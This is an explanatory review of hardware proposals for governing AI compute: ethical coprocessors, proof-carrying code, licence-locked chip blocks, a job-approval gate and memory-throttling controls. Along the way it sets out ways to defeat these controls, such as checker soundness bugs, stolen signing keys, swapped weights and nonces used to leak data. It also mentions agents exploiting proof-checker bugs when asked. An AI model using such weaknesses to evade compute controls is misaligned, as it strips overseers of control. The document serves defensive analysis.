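These results come from simulations. *Delay Insensitive Ternary Logic Utilizing CMOS and CNTFET* (Parameswaran Nair, 2012), the dissertation of the 2015 paper's first author, describes designing DITL circuits and simulating them at the transistor level. Such simulations are a normal step in circuit design, but a manufactured chip can perform differently.

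Nair and colleagues developed DITL partly to protect secrets. Attackers can sometimes work out the data inside a chip by measuring its timing, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. In the simulations, a conventional full adder's energy use varied by up to 313.4 per cent depending on its inputs, compared with 7.4 per cent for DITL. The smaller variation would help a chip hide an encryption key, but it would not help the chip detect a harmful request.

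Zhang and colleagues blame the limited adoption of clockless circuits on immature design software and the circuits' large area. Goukassian accepts that NCL typically needs two to four times the area of an equivalent clocked circuit. Zhang and colleagues propose stacking the transistors in two layers, which reduced the area of their NCL gates by 44 per cent, again in simulation.

The third voltage makes a ternary circuit more sensitive to noise. Goukassian would separate the three values at one quarter and three quarters of the supply voltage, so on a 1.1-volt chip an error of 0.275 volts could change one value into another. An ideal binary circuit on the same supply, with its boundary halfway, would tolerate errors of up to 0.55 volts. *An Asynchronous C-ternary Combinational logic for Low-Voltage Applications* explains that very low supply voltages make the middle value hard to represent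 reliably, and proposes a circuit to overcome this, which it simulates at 0.5 and 0.9 volts. A small verdict circuit could avoid the problem by using a higher voltage than the rest of the chip.

### What the journal articles cover

Goukassian's first article in *AI and Ethics*, "Auditable AI: tracing the ethical history of a model", is about records of how a model reached its ethical decisions. The second applies a related framework, called Ternary Logic, to the governance of economic institutions. The voltage scheme, the adder figures and the coprocessor are on the web pages. *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems* cites the journal publication as confirmation that Ternary Moral Logic is peer-reviewed research, but a journal's review of an article does not cover circuit claims on a separate page. The project's home page, *Ternary Moral Logic*, describes the whole scheme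 as a legal and technical framework, "not software, hardware, or consulting services".

The hardware pages vary in quality. *The Architecture of Ethical AGI* reports that hardware enforcement was "vastly superior" to software in "stress tests" where a system modified itself or faced hostile prompts, but it does not describe the tests or give any results. The page ends with notes about its colours and charts, including a confirmation that certain drawing tools were avoided. These notes look like leftover output from an AI system that generated the page.

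*Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance* is more careful. It leaves building a prototype processor, and comparing its performance with theory, to future work. It also acknowledges that hardware could enforce a constraint that fails to capture what people value, and that attackers with physical access to the chip would remain a risk. Goukassian therefore considers hardware enforcement necessary but not sufficient for the safety of superintelligent AI.

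Two related proposals add little evidence. *Ternary Logic Constitutional Survivability* assesses Goukassian's other framework and concludes that it would be only "partially enforceable" under hostile control and on contested hardware, and that it "collapses under inconvenient truth scenarios". This self-criticism is unusually candid, but it concerns a design rather than a working chip. *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems* also describes a Dual-Line Architecture, with a fast lane for conversation and a slow lane for actions such as financial transactions. The system pauses for 500 milliseconds when it detects a high-stakes request. The page refers to four engineering reports on this version but gives no measurements from them.

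### A hold before irreversible actions

The most useful idea in the proposal is a separate circuit that holds an irreversible action until it is approved. Engineers could build one from ordinary binary parts, using two AND gates to release the action only when three signals are all 1: the AI system has proposed the action, the evaluator has approved it, and the log has confirmed its entry. It would be harder to ensure that every such action must pass through the circuit and that the AI system can't forge the approval.

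Such a hold suits actions that are rare and slow. Goukassian expects governance to add less than 100 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a bank transfer. But if each token in a chatbot's answer needed a separate 100-millisecond check, the chatbot could produce only about ten tokens a second. Goukassian's design would clear routine situations automatically, but something has to decide which situations are routine before the full evaluation begins.

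A pause of 500 milliseconds may give another program time to check an order, but it is too short for a person to read and consider it. Goukassian recognises that a pause must also end, because an endless one looks the same as a deadlock, in which parts of a system wait for each other indefinitely. The main page suggests passing the case to a higher level of governance after a time limit, and forcing a decision if deliberation takes too long.

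If the system allows an action when the time for review runs out, an attacker only has to keep the reviewers busy. If it refuses, an attacker can block legitimate work but cannot get a prohibited action through by waiting. Refusal is a sensible default for a bank transfer or a chemical order, but it would be dangerous in a drone's motor controller, where even a half-second pause could skip more than a hundred corrections and cause a crash.

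Whoever controls the policy software would still determine what the evaluator approves. As a safeguard, Goukassian would require every policy change to come with a machine-checkable proof that the new version preserves the system's core safety properties.

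## Running only programs that carry a proof of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, would require a machine-checkable proof for every program that a powerful chip runs, not just for policy changes, as Goukassian does. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who has written about AI risk since the 2000s. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible, so people could control it by permitting only what comes with a proof of safety.

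### From specification to execution

A program that comes with a proof of safety is called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. The proof shows that the program meets a formal specification, a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant hardware" for hardware that itself provably meets a specification. One of their examples is a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code.

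A program would reach that GPU in five steps:

1. People write the specification, with AI helping them to find gaps.
2. A programmer or an AI writes a program to meet it.
3. The programmer or AI also writes a proof that the program meets it.
4. A checker, in the hardware or in a trusted operating system, confirms that every step of the proof follows from the previous ones.
5. The hardware runs the program if the proof passes, and otherwise refuses.

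"Provable contracts" extend the idea to other devices, such as drones, robots and DNA synthesisers. Secure hardware inside the device checks each action against a specification before the device can take it. The check might involve a proof, or only a digital signature. Meta-contracts would control who can write or change the other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a meta-contract at the highest level might encode basic human values. They do not explain how to write those values formally, and they list Asimov-style laws among the open problems.

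They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. The GPU, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attack could fail at any stage.

### A proof that a program stays in its own memory

Suppose a chip assigns a program 100 memory cells, with addresses 1000 to 1099, and the specification forbids the program to write anywhere else. The program sets all 100 cells to zero. It keeps a counter, $i$, that starts at 0. While $i < 100$, it writes a zero to address $1000 + i$ and adds 1 to $i$.

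To prove that this program is safe, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that is true whenever the program returns to the start of the loop. Here the invariant is that $i$ is a whole number and $i \ge 0$. The checker then works out from the program's code what the proof must establish:

| Requirement | Statement to prove |
|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | $0 \ge 0$ |
| Each pass through the loop keeps it true | If $i \ge 0$ and $i < 100$, then $i + 1 \ge 0$ |
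| Every write is within the assigned memory | If $i \ge 0$ and $i < 100$, then $1000 \le 1000 + i \le 1099$ |

All three statements are true and easy to prove, so the chip runs the program. If the programmer had typed $i \le 100$ by mistake, the last statement would be false, because $i = 100$ gives address 1100. No valid proof would exist, and the chip would refuse the program. Attaching a correct proof about some other program would also fail, because the checker takes the statements from the code the chip is about to run.

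The proof covers every pass through the loop without running any of them. A program that cleared a billion cells would need the same three statements with larger numbers. In 1996 Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed because they needed no further safety checks.

The toxicity predictor could also carry such a proof. The chip would then run it for both the drug company and the poisoner, because the program stays within its assigned memory no matter how someone uses its scores.

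### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are $2^{100}$ strings of length 100, or about $10^{30}$. Finding a proof may therefore require searching through a vast number of strings, but checking one only requires reading it once. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in a system called MetaMath in time proportional to their length.

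A proof is much easier to find if the problem can be split into parts. If a proof of $2n$ bits consists of two independent halves, searching for each half separately takes at most $2^n + 2^n$ tries instead of $2^{2n}$. For $n = 50$, that is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ instead of $10^{30}$. Programmers already divide large programs into small functions, which an AI could prove correct one at a time. The operating system could also record which programs had passed, so that it checked each proof only once.

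### Safe programs that the chip would refuse

Requiring a proof avoids the halting problem because the programmer has to find the proof and the chip only has to check it. The chip will reject some safe programs because nobody has proved them safe.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A program that searches for such numbers using exact arithmetic, and writes outside its memory only if it finds any, has always been safe, but nobody could have proved this before Andrew Wiles published his proof of the theorem in 1995. Even then, a chip could not have checked his proof. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete proof that a computer could check.

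Few useful programs depend on a famous theorem, but the problem also occurs in ordinary work. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core after a verifier checks them for unsafe memory access. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite a safe program because the verifier cannot prove it is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider such drawbacks acceptable because they think an unproved system is dangerous anyway. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They argue that, because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof must be violated in some case, and a powerful AI may find that case.

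This is correct in principle for a computer with a complete description. But a proof can exist that nobody has found. The only proof might consist of checking every state of the computer, which is impractical even for a tiny memory. Failure to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not show that the program has a flaw.

### What this means for neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn well. Training can improve a network through many small changes to its weights, while a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. Once a network has learned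 a good algorithm, ordinary code might run it just as efficiently.

An AI could write that code by explaining what it knows, as a scientist writes down a theory. Alternatively, a different AI could extract the algorithm from the network's weights, which would extend the field of mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI might already have to be as capable as a human to turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think safety measures would then come too late.

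A chip that ran only programs proven to give harmless answers could not run today's language models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof about such a model is worthless if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. In double precision, for instance, $10^{16} + 1$ rounds to $10^{16}$, so subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1.

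Programmers could still prove simpler facts about the software that runs a model, such as that it stays within its memory, stops after 10,000 tokens and sends its answers only to an approved address. These proofs are feasible because they do not depend on the values of the weights. For the same reason, they would remain valid if somebody replaced the weights with those of a model trained to help poisoners.

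Omohundro agrees that directly verifying large language models is probably impractical. He would instead place a gatekeeper between the model and the outside world. The gatekeeper would allow an action only if the model supplied a proof that the action met the specification. This would work for an action with a precise description, such as setting a motor's speed below a limit, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot's advice. Like Goukassian's coprocessor, the gatekeeper blocks actions but leaves every computation possible.

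Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so a developer who gave up neural networks would lose to competitors. Omohundro replies that developers can keep neural networks, because a powerful AI could accept formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, without having goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds considers such "tool AI" unstable, because a user can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks for the best next action and sends each answer to a robot. A gatekeeper inside the robot could still block the agent's actions if somebody had written a suitable specification.

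### The DNA synthesiser and the physical world

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may differ from the real world. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software has no internal faults, but the proof does not cover a torn parachute or a short circuit.

The argument has centred on DNA synthesisers, machines that build DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Critics took this to mean proving that a given sequence could not harm anyone, which would require a precise model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, scientists simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell. A human body has more than 30 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that a proof of safety would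 take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader criticism of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote. Its framework combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves an AI meets the specification if the model is right. Hatfield-Dodds says this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and how.

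Omohundro has replied that a biosafety board would work out which sequences are safe, and that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to do this. The board would keep a list of safe sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. In one version, the board digitally signs each approved sequence. The customer submits the sequence with its signature, and a secure circuit keeps the machine's pumps off unless the two match. The specification is short and involves no biology, because it requires only that the pumps never run without a valid signature for the exact sequence requested.

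This answers the objection about simulating the human body well, although the critics' reading of the 2023 paper was fair. It also makes the proposal much more modest, because the proof would show only that the machine follows the list, and people would remain responsible for what is on it. If the board approved two harmless fragments that a buyer could join into something dangerous, the machine would make both and still be following the list.

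Omohundro argues that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena and that engineers have reliable simplified models in their fields. He wants engineers to design systems whose safety can be proved, with the burden of proof on the builder. This is most convincing for something like a pump, which an engineer can simplify until its behaviour is easy to model. It is less convincing where the human body is involved, because nobody can redesign the body that way.

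Similar difficulties arise even when only software is involved. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists attack, because the proof only has to cover how that program responds to its inputs. Proving that the program never damages any other computer would require a description of those computers, including their undiscovered flaws. A series of ordinary database requests could trigger one of these flaws. The programmer could prove that the program never contacts another computer, but that restriction would rule out most useful agents.

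### AI now writes very long proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work routine, and cited a Meta system that had proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of MetaMath theorems.

AI systems have since become far better at this. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of AI agents 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt by 1,000 agents with no researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours with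 a proof one-seventh as long. The agents had help, including a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results proved in the earlier project.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work revealed 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument, which the project had to resolve.

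AI can also write some of the proofs about programs that such a chip would need. In a 2026 talk, *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean language, described a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Compression is a convenient case because much of the specification is obvious: decompressing a compressed file must return the original.

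Very long proofs are also harder to check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's first Fermat proof on his own machine and ran out of memory. He succeeded only when Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Compiling involves more than checking, and a programmer could do the extra work in advance, but a small circuit on a GPU would still be poorly suited to checking a proof of that size.

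A separate trusted computer could instead check the proof and sign the program. The chip would then verify only the signature, as an iPhone already does when it starts up. Safety would depend on the signing key as well as the proof, because anyone who stole the key could sign a program that had no proof.

### Mistakes in the checker

The scheme fails if the checker accepts a false proof. This happened to Lean in July 2026, when a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An independent checker also accepted the proof, because the version used was slightly outdated and had a different bug. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour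 of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

A chipmaker could not respond so quickly if the checker were part of the circuits, because the bug would remain in every chip already sold. Putting the checker in firmware would allow a fix, but whoever controlled the updates could also install a checker that accepted anything.

A better approach is to prove the checker correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduces con-leche, a Lean checker that has been proved unable to accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have faults, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust. A user can run both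 and compare the results.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. This exception seems reasonable because Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, checked the proof about con-leche.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a worry that AI agents would exploit bugs in a proof checker when they could not find a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but people trying to run prohibited programs on a chip would ask agents to do it.

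### Mistakes in the specification

A correct checker can only confirm that a program meets the specification it was given. Xena shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong, using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that leaves out the word "positive". Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Anyone trying to prove it would soon discover the mistake, because no proof exists.

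A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because a program can easily meet it. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. A reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed that the main theorem was included.

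Long specifications are also hard for people to check. Axiom's statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong version would probably be false and so impossible to prove. That reasoning does not work for a safety rule, because if the rule is too weak, harmful programs will have valid proofs too.

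Tegmark and Omohundro answer that people can start with requirements that are easy to specify, particularly in computer security. One example they give is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Proving this would prevent many attacks. But a stolen password is still a valid credential, so a computer could meet this specification and let a thief in.

AI can help translate a rule from ordinary into formal language, but nobody can automate the job completely. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem. They also found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not follow the written argument. As with the halting problem, their theorem concerns a general method, one that would work for all texts, but a chip designer needs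 only one correct specification, which experts can examine by hand. However, while mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means once somebody points out an ambiguity, people may still disagree about what counts as harm even after somebody carefully explains the alternatives.

### Does the chip match the proof?

A proof about hardware applies to a design, and the manufactured chip may differ from that design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2016, in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip during manufacture. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a program runs a certain rare instruction. After enough repetitions, it switches on a hidden circuit that gives the program full control of the machine. A proof about the original arrangement of logic gates would still be correct, but it would not cover the capacitor.

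Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a mathematical framework for physical devices, with limits on how far a real chip can depart from its description. They also want proofs that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering. They list both as unsolved problems. Better theorem-proving helps once somebody has written down what a chip is made of and what an attacker can do to it, but learning this requires measurements and experiments on real chips.

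## Chips that stop without a licence or slow down on command

A chip that only checks whether somebody outside has given permission does not have to judge a program or check a proof about it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an AI accelerator that would stop working unless its owner kept obtaining new licences. Ma and Forzani describe one that would run at full speed until it received a command to slow down. These are the two most detailed circuit designs for such a chip, and nobody has built either in silicon.

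### A licence for every block

Petrie's accelerator would contain thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each control an operation the chip cannot work without. A block might perform some of the chip's additions, or act as a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Petrie calls this operation the block's essential logic.

Each block works like the pedal that stops a train when the driver lifts their foot. A chip that needs regular permission to run will stop even if it has been stolen and no "off" signal can reach it because it is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

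A block goes through these steps:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to 0 and generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The manufacturer builds this key into the block's wiring.
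5. If the licence is genuine and matches the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and generates a new nonce.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by 1. At 0, the essential logic halts.

Suppose a block controls an adder and each licence is worth three additions. A real licence would cover trillions.

| Event | Allowance afterwards | Response of the block |
|---|---|---|
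| The power comes on | 0 | Shows nonce A |
| A program requests an addition | 0 | Refuses |
| A licence for nonce A arrives | 3 | Accepts it and shows nonce B |
| The program requests three additions | 0 | Performs them |
| The program requests a fourth | 0 | Refuses |
| The owner submits the licence for nonce A again | 0 | Rejects it, because the nonce is now B |

The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip need little protection. Altering a licence in transit invalidates its signature, and withholding it leaves the block locked. The private key never enters the chip, so nobody can extract it from there.

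The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, and the authoriser cannot revoke it. Petrie assumes two licences a day, so a busy chip could run for about 12 hours after its last approval. Withholding the next licence would interrupt a long training run but not a short toxicity calculation. An owner could also save the allowance for later by leaving a licensed chip switched on but idle.

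Shorter licences would reduce this delay but require many more signatures. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day at two per block, or about 230,000 a second. If each block needed a new licence every minute, the interval Mark Nitzberg suggested for messages to each chip, the authoriser would have to sign about 170 million a second. Short licences would also make chips more vulnerable to network failures. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for the owner to restore communication by another route.

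An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would check licences in firmware. NVIDIA's H100 seems to have the most important security features this needs, including protection against reinstalling old firmware, so this approach would be quicker to deploy. Petrie, who wrote both papers, now warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the authoriser stopped issuing them, so the earlier paper suggests that regulators could require proof that a chip had used its old licences before granting more.

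### The area and the odds

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates, which makes 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.005,$$

or 0.5 per cent. This is a count of transistors and not a finished layout. Engineers would still have to fit the blocks between circuits that must deliver their results within a fraction of a nanosecond. Petrie suggests placing them where the timing is less tight, but accepts that they could complicate the chip's physical design.

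If a nonce ever repeated, an old licence would work again. A 128-bit nonce has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing licence at about $10^{-25}$, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. A footnote derives that total from 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, but those numbers give only 3.65 trillion. The stated total requires 10,000 blocks per chip, the number that the paper uses for the area:

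$$\frac{10^4 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 365 \times 5}{2^{128}} \approx \frac{3.65 \times 10^{13}}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 10^{-25}.$$

An attacker who generated a billion new nonces every second for five years would have about one chance in 60 million of finding a match.

These odds hold only if the nonces are truly random. Each block would generate them with a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips at slightly irregular intervals. If somebody could make those intervals predictable, the nonces might repeat, so Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness.

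The nonces must also leave the chip, which could worry the owner of a data centre that is deliberately isolated from the internet. Encrypted data looks random, so a malicious block could send out stolen information disguised as nonces. Petrie acknowledges this concern and estimates the output at only about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes.

### Why thousands of blocks favour the defender

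In computer security, an attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. Petrie argues that thousands of separate locks reverse this. Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block, without damaging the chip, 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about one in 22,000. The same attacker would almost always defeat a single lock. Simply destroying the blocks would not work, because each one does part of the chip's real work. The design puts the transistors for security right beside those for the essential logic, so that any tampering risks breaking both.

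The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. A design flaw shared by every block, a weakness in the signature method or a stolen private key could open them all. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would replace the random nonce with a permanent counter, which needs about 2,000 one-time fuses for five years of daily licences. Others would share secret keys with the authoriser, in case quantum computers become able to forge ordinary signatures.

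One variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also has, and each nonce selects 50 of them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, leaving an attacker with 25 unknown bits for a typical nonce. Trying all $2^{25}$ combinations at one a second would take about a year. The attack would take less time if the attacker could keep requesting new nonces until one had fewer unknown bits.

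An attacker might also need only part of the chip. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some of their cores switched off, so a chip with half its cores unlocked could still be useful. Some programs might avoid the locks by using only circuits that no block controls, since software can often replace a missing operation with others. Petrie would audit the layout to make sure that every path through the chip has several blocks controlling it.

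The design aims to prevent people from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so it does not have to make each chip unbreakable. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, which could spend at most $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Stopping a government that works openly on chips it already holds would be much harder, and Petrie treats this as a more ambitious goal.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the scattered blocks with two other ways to meter a chip's work. One is a single "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to shield than thousands of blocks but would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The other, which is the cheapest option, is to add licensed limits to the counters already in the H100. Those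 counters are also the easiest to defeat, because firmware can reach them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Petrie's blocks are redundant, but no single barrier protects them all.

### Licences for particular jobs

A licence in Petrie's main design permits a certain amount of computation of any kind, including a poisoner's use of the toxicity predictor. The paper does not cover how to decide who gets a licence, although it mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers.

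As future work, Petrie suggests licences that would permit only specific model weights or approved workloads. The blocks could also keep a signed record of the computations they had allowed. Petrie does not explain how a block would recognise an approved model. A block that controls one adder handles only a tiny part of the model, so some other circuit would have to identify the whole job and send the blocks a signal that nobody could fake.

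The circuit described in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) is the closest thing to a working version. It requires separate approval for every job an accelerator runs. Ordinarily, a processor sets up a job by writing to the accelerator's registers, small storage locations that hold its instructions. These writes specify where to find the inputs and weights, where to put the result and how large the matrices are. The last write starts the job. The accelerator runs whatever the registers contain at that moment, even if faulty or hostile software has changed one of the addresses.

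In El-Hadedy's system, the processor has no connection to those registers. A separate circuit board, called the authority, encrypts the 12 register writes of an approved job and attaches a sequence number and a tag that exposes any alteration. A gate in front of the accelerator holds the whole job until it has verified the tag and confirmed that the number is higher than any it has accepted. It then records the number as used and writes to the registers itself.

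Holding the whole job back prevents a trick in which software joins the first part of one approved job to the last part of another. In El-Hadedy's simulation, 8,000 of 11,000 such mixtures started an unapproved job when the gate checked each write separately, and none did when it checked whole jobs.

For the hardware test, El-Hadedy built the gate on an FPGA, in front of an accelerator running a small language model. Each pass through the model's 30 layers takes 210 jobs. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It refused 12,600 jobs that had been altered after approval and 2,100 that had already run. The check added about 10 microseconds to each job, or 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of its running time. A machine-checked proof shows that, if the cipher circuit works correctly, the gate's design never releases a write without a valid tag and a new number, whatever inputs it receives.

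The gate still could not enforce a licence for one particular model. An approval fixes only the address of the weights, so software could put a different model at that address and the gate would release the job. The gate also lasts only as long as the FPGA keeps its configuration. El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the chip, and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

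Approving every job separately would be a lot of work for the authority. A language model makes roughly one pass for each token it writes, so at 210 jobs a pass, a 500-token answer would require about 105,000 approvals. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority takes to prepare and deliver them.

### Slowing a GPU through its memory

Ma and Forzani's controls limit how quickly numbers reach a GPU's arithmetic circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than its main memory can supply them, so it keeps copies of data it may soon need in smaller, faster memories. On NVIDIA's A100, which they simulated, each core has its own shared memory for the calculations running on it, and all the cores use a larger L2 cache.

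A language model uses these memories differently when it reads a prompt than when it writes an answer. During reading, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. It can fetch a piece of data once and use it in many calculations, so prefill depends on keeping that data close by. During writing, called decode, the model produces one token at a time. The chip has to go through the model's weights again for each token and does little arithmetic with each weight, so a delay in fetching them is likely to slow the chip down.

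The researchers simulated how four controls affect the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a model's running time. At its strongest setting, each control cuts a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or, for latency, makes the delay eight times as long.

| Control | What it restricts | Cut in prefill speed | Cut in decode speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 associativity | The number of places where the cache can put a given piece of data, from 16 down to 2 | 80% | 3% |
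| L2 latency | How soon the cache handles a request | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | How often the cache can send data back | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports | How many sections of shared memory a core can use at once, from 32 down to 4 | 63% | 17% |

Added latency hardly affects prefill because a core has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits. Reducing associativity makes the cache discard data that prefill would have used again, but decode reuses so little data that it barely slows down. Slowing both phases would therefore require at least two controls.

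Ma and Forzani also tested some controls they rejected. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache cut prefill speed by 87 per cent and decode speed by 59 per cent, but changing clock speeds also affects most other programs. They also tried shrinking the cache by reducing the number of sets, the groups into which it sorts data. A larger cut sometimes slowed the model less than a smaller one, because changing the number of sets also changed which pieces of data competed for the same space.

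The chosen controls need very little new hardware. The paper measures their cost in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. The associativity control needs a 16-bit mask for each of eight settings in each of the cache's 40 banks:

$$16 \times 8 \times 40 = 5{,}120.$$

The paper gives this figure as "per level", but it is the total for all eight levels. The latency control needs 10,680 flip-flops and the bandwidth control 10,400, mostly to hold data while it waits. The shared-memory control needs none. At a few dozen transistors per flip-flop, all four controls would add roughly a million transistors, plus some simple logic, to a chip that has 54 billion.

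The chip can change a setting in one clock cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. In the simulations of prefill, this took about 5,000 cycles with the strongest shared-memory setting, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz. The bandwidth control took 5,000 to 7,000 cycles. The associativity control took about 80,000, because data already in the closed parts of the cache stays usable until the program moves on to other data. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but the correct figure is

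$$\frac{80{,}000}{1.41 \times 10^9\ \text{per second}} \approx 57\ \text{microseconds}.$$

Either time is short compared with most AI jobs. Checking that a command to slow down was genuine would probably take longer than changing the setting.

### Results for whole models and other programs

To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The slowdowns were similar to those for single matrix multiplications. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was much less sensitive to L2 latency during decode, but it took up too little of the running time to change the totals much. However, the simulated conversations were no longer than 4,096 tokens, and attention takes more time as a conversation grows. The latency control might therefore have less effect on an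 agent with 100,000 tokens in its context.

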